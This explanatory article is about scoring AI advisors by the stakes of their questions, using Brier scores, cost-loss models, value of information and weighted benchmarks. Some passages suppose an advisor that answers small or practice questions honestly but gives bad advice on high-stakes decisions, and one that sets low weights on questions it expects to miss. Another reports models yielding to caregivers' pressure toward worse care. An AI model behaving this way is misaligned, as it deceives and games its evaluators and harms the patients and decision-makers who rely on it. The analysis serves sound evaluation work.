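# Stakes-matched track records and stake-weighted scoring of AI advisors

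## Track records, scores and why the stakes of a question matter

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make decisions. It may be a general chatbot that someone asks about changing careers, or a specialised program that gives an investment fund the odds of an interest-rate cut. Its track record consists of its past answers and what turned out to be true, and is the obvious thing to check before trusting its next answer. Most published records count every question equally, so an advisor can do well on thousands of minor questions, do badly on the handful that matter most, and still show an excellent average. One remedy is stake-weighted scoring, which weights each question by its consequences. Another is a stakes-matched track record, which includes only questions about as consequential as the one at hand.

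Among AI advisors, forecasters have the best-documented track records. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the usual design as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7%, after a five-minute run that used 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts can't be scored until the question's resolution in 2040, when the answer becomes known.

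### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 7% is neither right nor wrong, so forecasts can't be scored by counting correct answers. The usual measure is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines it as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an advisor gives an 80% chance that a supplier will deliver on time, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the delivery is on time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is late. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always answering 50%, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

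The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the advisor states the probability it believes. Let q be the advisor's belief and p the probability it states. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. An advisor whose actual estimate is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if it states 80%, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

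This property is easy to lose by accident. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a leading benchmark of AI forecasters called ForecastBench, began publishing a "Brier Index" in place of the raw Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome. An advisor that believes an event is 80% likely therefore does best by stating 100%, which lowers its expected error from 0.32 to 0.20. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and published an addendum explaining that the ranking is unaffected because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

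### Two ways to make consequence count

The stake of a question is how much worse things go if the decision follows a wrong answer instead of a right one. If a firm would lose $2 million more by acting on a wrong forecast than on a right one, the stake is $2 million. Stake-weighted scoring turns each stake into a consequence weight, w, multiplies the question's score, s, by it, and divides by the total weight:

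stake-weighted score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

The result is useful to someone who must choose between advisors for work that includes both large and small matters, and who cares about the total damage from bad answers.

A stakes-matched record includes only questions about as consequential as the one now being asked, such as those with stakes of $1 million to $10 million. Good answers about office supplies don't improve the record, however many there are. A board deciding on a $5 million contract can therefore use it to judge whether the advisor has earned trust on decisions of that size.

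Suppose an advisor answers all 990 minor questions correctly and 5 of 10 major ones. If every question counts equally, it scores 995 out of 1,000, or 99.5%. If each minor question has a weight of 1 and each major question a weight of 100, the correct answers carry a weight of 990 + 500 = 1,490 out of a possible 990 + 1,000 = 1,990, and the score drops to 74.9%. On the major questions alone, the advisor scores 50%.

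The same figures look worse as Brier scores. If the advisor stated every answer with full certainty, each correct answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1. Its average is then 0.005 with equal counting, 0.251 with the weights, and 0.5 on the major questions. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the advisor did about as well as that forecaster by the weighted measure and twice as badly on the major questions.

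Weighting can also reverse a ranking. A second advisor might get 940 of the minor questions right and 9 of the major ones. With equal counting it scores 94.9%, well behind the first advisor, but with the weights it scores 92.5% and is well ahead. If a major error does a hundred times as much harm as a minor one, the second advisor would have been the better one to follow, because its mistakes add up to 150 units of harm, against 500 for the first.

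The first advisor's score depends heavily on the weight of 100. With a weight of 10 the advisor would still score 95.4%, and with 1,000 the score would fall to 54.5%. Ten major questions are also little evidence for any verdict, even though they carry half the total weight.

### Why accuracy might change with the stakes

If an advisor were equally accurate at every stake, all three ways of counting would agree on average, and equal counting would be the sensible choice because it uses the data most fully. The reason to use the other two is that accuracy may differ between small questions and large ones.

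An advisor's accuracy may differ on consequential questions because they are harder, or less like anything it has met before. There is some evidence of such a difference in human crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Across the whole sample, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the platforms systematically overestimated or underestimated what would happen. These were collective forecasts, so the finding applies to a single AI advisor only by analogy.

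For AI forecasters, the evidence is mostly missing. In his July essay, Alexander accepts their skill on elections and on wars within the year, but notes that there is less data on long-term, society-wide or truly strange events. He asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question lay outside what such systems are probably good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. A track record on comparable questions would have given him a better basis for that decision than his own preference.

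Major decisions can also call for kinds of help that minor ones never test. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compares the advice its writer hoped for with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave in a few invented scenarios. When the head of an AI company asked whether to pause development after safety staff reported worrying anomalies, the models mostly produced detailed strategic analysis and rarely asked whether the decision needed a better process or more people involved. They did acceptably on a product manager's question about changing jobs, so a track record made up of career questions would not have exposed this weakness. The comparison is one person's judgement after a couple of days' work, and the writer calls the conclusions very tentative.

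The other reason for a gap is that the advisor may behave differently when there is more to gain. A seller can build a reputation on cheap goods before cheating on an expensive one, and an AI advisor that can tell large decisions from small ones could in principle do the same, whether by design or as a by-product of its training. Practice questions as hard as the real ones would expose an advisor that struggles with unfamiliar problems, but not one that answers practice questions honestly and gives bad advice only on real decisions.

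### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting projects. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that superforecasters outperformed the best language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger the following year, found superforecasters still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The update projected that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

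In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not demonstrate it either. The Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and fit parity better than an AI lead.

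Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison was a snapshot from July 2024, of individuals who worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. The company also objected that the questions were unlike those decision-makers bring to it, and that some systems might just be repeating betting-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

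The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point about prices holds up. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores on questions taken from prediction markets and public forecasting sites. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and after correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the failure to beat them is not particular to AI systems.

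FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, meets some of Good Judgment's objections because it collects new human forecasts each season. In the Spring 2026 round, Metaculus gave its ten professionals three days per question and let them see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. The professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots was 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in Spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the Summer season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

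The points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, 0.26 points is roughly the difference between saying 80% and 79.8%. Individual professionals still held the top four places on the combined leaderboard.

On ordinary short-range questions, the best AI systems and the best people are now too close to separate, and opinion has shifted with the results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged language models close to human performance, though by then he was working with Preseen. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) went further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He said the next problem is how that success decays on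 other kinds of question.

### Whether consequence enters these results

Neither benchmark weights questions by their stakes, although neither gives every question equal weight. ForecastBench draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and inflation, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Bastani and colleagues explain that it averages each half separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. In the superforecasters' case, Dominus notes, 57 resolved market questions count as much as 521 data questions. Each market question therefore has about nine times the weight of a data question, only because fewer market questions have resolved.

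Within each half, all questions have equal weight. A question on whether Summer McIntosh would keep her world record in the 400-metre medley counts as much as one on whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average. Among the market questions, one about goals by Messi and Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as much as one about 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the United States.

ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the method, which subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score and then adds back the average difficulty. A score of 0.25 on a question with difficulty 0.30, where the average is 0.10, becomes 0.05. This allows a fair comparison between forecasters who answered different questions, but a question's difficulty doesn't determine how much it matters. Whether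 a swimming record will be broken, for example, can be hard to predict and matter to very few people. The adjustment can also mislead someone deciding whether to rely on an advisor at all, because it reduces the penalty for errors on questions that everybody finds hard, while the person who acts on a wrong answer bears the loss however hard the question was.

The resolved questions also don't look much like the ones that large decisions depend on. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) observed that they lean towards the shortest time horizons and questions drawn from data series. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of certainty, so the market had nearly settled them before any forecaster answered.

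FutureEval averages the head-to-head scores, and in the Spring round every question that the professionals answered had a weight of 1. Some bot-only questions had other weights, but Metaculus set these to offset overlap between questions whose outcomes might move together. Removing those weights left the same ten bots on top, with eighth and tenth place swapped. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus already lists weights on the question pages, so a weight for consequences could go there too. To set one, someone would have to decide how much harm a wrong answer about Tesla's deliveries would do, and to whom.

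## How to put a number on the consequence of a question

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what people do with it, so a consequence weight has to start from a decision. For example, a wrong forecast of Tesla's deliveries does no harm to someone who is only curious, but an investor who trades on it may lose a lot of money.

### One question, two error costs

Suppose a river town must decide tonight whether to evacuate. Evacuating costs $1 million. If people stay and the river floods, the loss is $50 million, including a dollar value for deaths and injuries. For simplicity, assume that evacuation prevents all of that loss.

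If the probability of a flood is q, staying costs an average of $50q million, while leaving costs $1 million whether or not it floods. Leaving is cheaper when 50q is greater than 1, which is when q is above 2%.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the general rule that protecting against an event is worthwhile when its probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent. The real ratios he collects are small, such as 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses the model to judge forecasts of extreme rain by how much they would save people who act on them.

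In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the model to the fable and suggest that the shepherd boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. If the sheep at risk were worth 50 times the work the villagers lost by running up the hill, the villagers should have come whenever the chance of a wolf was above 2%, and tolerated up to 49 false alarms for each real wolf.

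If the town stays and the flood comes, it loses $50 million when leaving would have cost $1 million, so the error costs $49 million. If it leaves and no flood comes, the error costs the $1 million it spent on leaving. The question therefore has a different stake for each wrong answer. Anyone who wants a single weight has to choose one figure or combine the two, and the larger figure is the cautious choice.

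This problem doesn't show up in plain accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that counting correct answers treats both errors as equally bad. A town that saw them that way would stay until the risk passed 50%.

The model can also be used in reverse, to infer the stakes from the risk at which someone would act. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains, for medical risk models, that each threshold for action corresponds to exactly one ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. An official who can't put a number on the harm of a flood may still know at what risk she would evacuate. If she says 5%, she is treating a missed flood as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because 95 divided by 5 is 19.

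The threshold also determines which forecasting errors do damage. The town stays if the forecast is 1% and leaves if it is 3%. If the flood comes, staying costs $49 million more than leaving, but the two forecasts have almost the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.94. Forecasts of 20% and 60% score 0.64 and 0.16, a much bigger difference, even though the town leaves in both cases. As Flores and colleagues explain, this happens because the Brier score averages the cost of errors evenly over all possible thresholds, as if towns were equally likely to act at 2%, 50% or 90%.

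### What advice is worth

How consequential a question is depends on how much harm an error would do and on whether the advice would change what anyone does. Decision theorists capture both with the value of information, the most a decision-maker should be willing to pay for an answer before choosing.

For perfect advice, the calculation is short. Without advice, the town takes the cheaper option and pays either $1 million or 50q million on average, whichever is less. With perfect advice, it evacuates only when a flood is coming, which costs q million on average. The value of perfect advice, in millions of dollars, is therefore

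min(1, 50q) − q.

| Flood risk before advice | Average cost without advice | Average cost with perfect advice | Value of perfect advice | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.50 million | $0.01 million | $0.49 million | 0.08 bits |
| 2% | $1 million | $0.02 million | $0.98 million | 0.14 bits |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.10 million | $0.90 million | 0.47 bits |
| 60% | $1 million | $0.60 million | $0.40 million | 0.97 bits |

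At a risk of 1%, the town would stay if it had no advice. Perfect advice gets it out on one night in a hundred and saves $49 million each time. At 60%, the town would leave even without advice, so perfect advice only spares it a wasted evacuation on 40 nights in a hundred. Advice is worth least on the most dangerous of the four nights. It is worth most at 2%, where staying and leaving cost the same on average.

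Real advice is worth less than perfect advice, and sometimes nothing. Suppose an advisor warns of 80% of floods but also raises the alarm on 10% of dry nights. When the risk is 2%, a town that follows the advisor pays $314,000 on average instead of $1 million. When the risk is 10%, following the advisor costs $1.17 million on average, because the advisor misses two floods in every hundred nights. Evacuating every time would be cheaper, so the town should ignore the advisor.

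Richardson found a similar pattern in five-day forecasts of rain. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but was of no value to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) likewise states that forecasts are most valuable to users whose ratio equals the event's usual frequency. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of Richardson's users, because each user could act at a different threshold.

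*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses "value of information" in a different sense, to mean the average reduction in uncertainty about a later event, estimated from movements in prediction-market prices. The last column of the table shows this reduction for perfect advice about the flood. It is highest at 60%, where the town gains least. Dai and colleagues note that measures of this kind can rank the same questions differently, so a measure of how informative a question is can't simply serve as its consequence weight.

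### Large decisions with small stakes

A question's weight should reflect the expected benefit of a correct answer, which can be much smaller than the amount of money involved in the decision. Suppose a company is choosing between two sites for a $200 million factory and asks an advisor which region will have cheaper electricity. Picking the wrong site would add $3 million to the factory's costs. The board already leans towards one site, and thinks there is one chance in ten that a correct answer would make it switch and save that $3 million. The expected benefit of a correct answer is therefore $300,000.

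The decision concerns a $200 million factory, but an error would cost $3 million. Since only a tenth of the decision depends on the advice, a correct answer is worth about $300,000 on average. A weight based on the factory's price would overstate that value by a factor of more than 600.

Severity suits a record meant to show how much damage an advisor's errors would do if people acted on them, and it matches the definition of a stake. The value of information is better for deciding whether advice is worth buying, but it requires an estimate of what the person would have done without the advice. Few people write that down, so an outsider will find the value of information harder to check.

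Medical evaluations tend to grade severity. For example, *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies bad advice by how serious the harm would be if it occurred, without considering how likely it is. This is a reasonable way to describe a bad answer, but using it as a weight would count a remote danger as heavily as an equally severe but probable one.

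### Setting weights before or after the outcome

Someone who sets a question's weight before the answer arrives has to guess how much harm an error would do. If they wait until afterwards, they can use the actual loss, but knowing the outcome changes how people judge the same decision.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people about a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.81 on average if they had read that the operation succeeded and 0.45 if they had read that it failed. The effect was weaker but still present among people who said that outcomes should not count.

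Experience does not remove the bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports on 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors, who scored diagnostic decisions in written cases that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 was a fail.

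Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents and varied only the harm to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Ratings of how important it was to investigate, which are closer to a consequence weight, rose from 4.09 to 4.73. Specialists in patient safety showed the same tendencies, but less strongly.

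Nobody in these experiments was weighting the questions in an advisor's record, but a rater who set weights afterwards would also know the outcome. If no flood came, the rater would see at most a wasted evacuation and might give the flood question a small weight. After a flood, the same question would seem to deserve a very large one. Near misses would therefore count for almost nothing, even though the town had just as much at stake when it asked. Weights that depend on the outcome can also give an advisor a reason to misstate its probabilities.

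Weights set early can turn out wrong because some consequences are impossible to foresee. A manufacturer might put a weight of $500 on whether a box of rubber seals will arrive on time, then lose a week's production when the box is late. The fairest response is probably to keep the original weight in the score, publish the actual loss beside it, and give similar questions a higher weight in future. If the manufacturer does revise old weights, the people revising them should not know what the advisor predicted, so that they can't favour or punish it.

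### Whose losses count

A wrong answer can harm someone other than the person who asked the question. Mishra and colleagues tested AI advisors on 450 such cases, involving children, pets and older adults. Over five turns of conversation, models that had begun with appropriate advice switched to inappropriate advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often when the caregiver pressed for a clinically worse option. In a comparison limited to older adults, the effect was about the same whether the patient or the patient's adult child expressed the preference. If the adult child also set the scoring weights, the inconvenience of a treatment might count for more than the harm of going without it.

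Governments have to decide whose gains and losses count whenever they compare costs and benefits. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents, including effects on health, wellbeing and the distribution of gains and losses. A weight based on that definition would leave out a flood in another country, which would make no sense for an advisor with users there.

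Adding up financial losses treats a lost dollar as equally bad for everyone. *Accounting for risk aversion, income distribution and social welfare in cost-benefit analysis* criticises the usual valuation of flood protection for this, since the same loss hurts a poorer household more. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, losing $10,000 hurts a household living on $20,000 a year about 13.5 times as much as one living on $200,000.

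How much extra weight to give poorer people is a moral choice that governments can reverse. Equitable Growth (2025) notes that this kind of weighting has rarely been used in practice, and that the Trump administration rescinded Biden-era revisions on it in 2025.

The flood calculation also assumes that the town cares only about its average cost over many nights, which Richardson points out as a limitation of the cost-loss model. If a $50 million loss would bankrupt the town, it has reason to evacuate at risks well below 2% and to give a missed flood more than 49 times the weight of a false alarm.

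### Choosing a scale

Raters often find it easier to call an error "minor" or "catastrophic" than to put a price on it. They then number the grades from 1 to 5, which makes it easy to do arithmetic that isn't valid for them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such grades are ordinal, meaning that they show the order but not the distance between grades. A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

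One of Krisper's examples compares two fuel leaks. The first releases an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The second releases ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest grade for frequency, but the first would count as negligible in severity and get a lower overall risk, even though it releases more than five times as much fuel.

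Some evaluators take the highest grade instead of adding grades together. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, grades six kinds of risky language in medical answers from 0 to 5 and uses the maximum as the overall risk, because severity is "ordinal, not additive". Doshi separately counts how many kinds of risk are present, since the maximum is the same for one grave problem as for six. However, Doshi also averages the grades of three judges. According to *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), averaging raters' grades on similar scales in radiotherapy is unjustified because the grades are ordinal.

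Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) defend ordinal grades in *AI Harmonics*, arguing that precise figures for the severity of AI harms are often arbitrary. Krisper prefers numerical ranges that express raters' uncertainty. Grades may be enough for ranking harms, which requires only an order. But calculating a stake-weighted score involves multiplication and addition, so someone must first decide how many minor errors are as bad as one catastrophe.

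The consequence of a question can be measured in money, but a single question can then outweigh all the others in the record. Two common remedies are to use the logarithm of the stake and to cap the stake at some maximum. The table below shows the share of the total weight that each method would give to five invented questions from an electricity company. The grades run from 1 for the printers to 5 for the dam, and their column shows the shares that result if someone adds the grades up anyway.

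| Question | Stake | Grades added | Money | Logarithm | Money, capped at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the new printers arrive this week? | $1,000 | 6.7% | 0.0001% | 10.7% | 0.005% |
| Will the landlord renew the car-park lease? | $10,000 | 13.3% | 0.001% | 14.3% | 0.05% |
| Will a parts supplier go bankrupt? | $100,000 | 20.0% | 0.01% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Will the regulator approve a price rise? | $10 million | 26.7% | 0.99% | 25.0% | 49.7% |
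| Will the dam hold this winter? | $1 billion | 33.3% | 99.0% | 32.1% | 49.7% |

Suppose advisor A answers every question correctly except the one about the dam, and advisor B answers only that one correctly. If the company acts on their answers, A's one error costs $1 billion and B's four errors cost about $10 million.

| Method | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 20% |
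| Grades added | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Money | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Logarithm | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| Money, capped at $10 million | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Worst error (lower is better) | Grade 5 | Grade 4 |

Only the money weights and the worst-error rule put B ahead. With logarithms, the dam has three times the weight of the printers, although its stake is a million times as large. The cap gives the dam the same weight as the price rise, and the two advisors score almost the same. Logarithmic weights also depend on the unit of money. If the company counts in thousands of dollars, the printers have a weight of zero and A's score falls from 67.9% to 53.8%.

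The money weights describe the damage correctly, but they make the dam question count for so much that five answers provide little more evidence than one. B may have been lucky about the dam. A company that wants to know the total cost of past errors should still use money, and can show separately how much of the result comes from the largest question. Logarithms and caps make a score less dependent on one answer, but they understate catastrophe, so a good score on such a scale is weak evidence that an advisor is safe to follow on a question like the dam.

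### Who sets the weights

The user usually knows most about the decision, such as what an evacuation would cost and what the alternatives are. But users may not bear the losses, and they rarely have time to estimate the stakes of every question. An outside panel can include the people who would bear the losses, as Vei and colleagues propose for AI harms, though it will be slower and know less about each case. Another AI model can rate thousands of questions cheaply, but may overlook the same things as the advisor. The advisor could draft the estimate, but someone else should approve it, because an advisor that sets its own weights can give low weights to the questions it expects to get wrong.

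A weight can occasionally come from measurement instead of a rater. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) weights forecasts of economic indicators by how strongly each announcement moves markets, which puts 79% of the weight on four of the 16 indicators. This method doesn't work for most questions, because no market reacts to their answers.

When several raters grade the same questions, their agreement shows how far the weights depend on who set them. The percentage of matching grades is a poor guide, because raters who call nearly everything minor will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

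kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each call 20% of questions grave, they will agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters and can treat a gap of one grade as a smaller disagreement than a gap of four.

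Agreement about severity can be very low even among experts. In Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, clinicians graded 572 of language models' wrong answers to radiology questions. They rated 72% of the errors as moderate or high in severity, but their agreement was close to chance (kappa = 0.02). The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the errors were, and weights based on the grades would mostly reflect who did the grading.

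The AI judges in Doshi's evaluation agreed more on instructions about doses (alpha 0.71), which a judge can recognise from the wording, than on risky mentions of dangerous medicines (alpha 0.19), which call for more clinical judgement. Clear examples for each grade may help, such as Doshi's use of "stop your insulin" to illustrate a 5. Even high agreement would not prove the grades correct, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

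Raters can disagree about how much more a major question matters than a minor one and still agree on which advisor is better. In the earlier example of 990 minor questions and 10 major ones, the first advisor got 5 major questions wrong, while the second got 50 minor questions and 1 major question wrong. If a major question has w times the weight of a minor one, their weighted errors total 5w and 50 + w, which are equal when w is 12.5. If one rater thinks a major error is 50 times as bad as a minor one and another thinks it is 200 times as bad, both would choose the second advisor. Their disagreement would change the choice only if one put the figure below 12.5 and the other put it above.

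## AI evaluations that already weight questions by consequence

A few AI benchmarks already weight some answers more heavily than others, based on doctors' ratings of harm, share price movements, or what people pay for a piece of work. These are easier to obtain than an estimate of the losses each error would cause, but none is quite the same as a stake.

### Doctors' ratings of harm

A family doctor who is unsure how to treat a patient can write to a specialist, who gives advice based on the patient's records. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adapts 100 of these electronic consultations into NOHARM, a test of AI medical advice. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist.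 Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication beforehand, which the researchers present as the weaker answer. Each case also has ten variants that change details but not the right advice, making 1,100 tasks.

To find out what an advisor might recommend, the researchers collected 17,278 suggestions from eight language models and merged similar ones into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission. The error is mild if the action is rated 3 or 7, moderate if it is rated 2 or 8, and severe if it is rated 1 or 9.

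Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The main score, called F1, combines precision, which falls when the advisor recommends something harmful, with recall, which falls when it leaves out something necessary:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

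F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission would be severe (weight 24), two whose omission would be moderate (weight 8 each) and four whose omission would be mild (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 44. An advisor recommends all but the first and adds an unsuitable drug that could do moderate harm (weight 8). Its weighted precision is 20/28, or 71%, its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%, and its F1 score is 56%. With equal weights, precision and recall would both be 6/7, and the F1 score would be 86%.

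Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

A hypothetical advisor that never recommends anything would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, there was no action whose omission all three doctors considered severe. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of that 37%, and the best system's was less than a tenth of it. Omissions have to count because an evaluation that counted only harmful recommendations would give the advisor that recommends nothing a perfect record.

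These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete and followed it without further thought, not how often patients were injured. The grading program was also strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

### Multipliers chosen for stability

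The weights of 1, 8 and 24 do not come from any measurement of harm. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights, ranked the systems with each, and compared every ranking with those from slightly different combinations. They measured the similarity with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

They then chose the lowest weights for which tau reached 0.95. The 24 systems form 276 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means that about seven pairs reverse their order.

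This means the ranking does not depend on small changes in an arbitrary number, but it is no evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Once severe errors carry most of the weight, raising their weight further may change the ranking little, so much larger multipliers could be just as stable. The comparison with neighbouring weights also doesn't show how far the ranking differs from one with equal weights, which the paper does not report. The ranking barely changed when the researchers penalised long answers or left out whole categories of action, but neither test varied the severity weights.

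The ratings behind the weights are less certain than the doctors' 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions suggests, because ratings counted as agreeing if they fell within three adjacent points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement that an action is needed, although they mean that omitting it would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The benchmark treats a harm as severe only when all three doctors do. If two doctors rate an action 9 and the third rates it 8, its weight drops from 24 to 8. This rule stops one doctor's high rating from dominating a case, but it probably understates some real dangers.

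The severity weights also apply only within a case, because every case has the same weight in the final average. Missing one of four mild actions in a low-risk case can therefore lower the score as much as missing one of four severe actions in a dangerous one. A hospital that wanted to compare advisors by the total harm they might do would have to weight the cases too. It could also use the severe-error rate, which needs no multipliers but doesn't measure milder harms.

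### Movements in share prices

Stock markets can supply weights without raters. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* introduces LiveMacroEval, a benchmark in which AI agents search the web and forecast 16 US economic figures, updating them every hour until the official announcement. The benchmark gives forecasts more weight if the announcement usually has a strong effect on the market.

Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so the benchmark looks at surprises. If X is the published figure, C is the median forecast of the economists whom Bloomberg surveys, and σ is the usual size of a surprise for that figure, the standardised surprise is

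S = (X − C) / σ.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of surprise moves share prices:

r = βS + u.

Here r is the change in S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the announcement to 30 minutes after it, β is the effect of a surprise of the usual size, and u is the part of the change that the surprise does not explain. When several figures are released at once, the equation includes a term for each. The estimates use 2,163 announcement times from January 2010 to October 2025 and a method that limits the influence of extreme days. The researchers fixed these estimates before scoring any forecasts.

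When consumer price inflation exceeds expectations by one standard surprise, share prices fall by about 0.11%. An equally unusual surprise in existing home sales moves them by less than 0.005%. The score uses squared errors, so each indicator's weight is proportional to the square of this price effect, β. Consumer price inflation therefore gets 33% of the total weight, and existing home sales get 0.06%.

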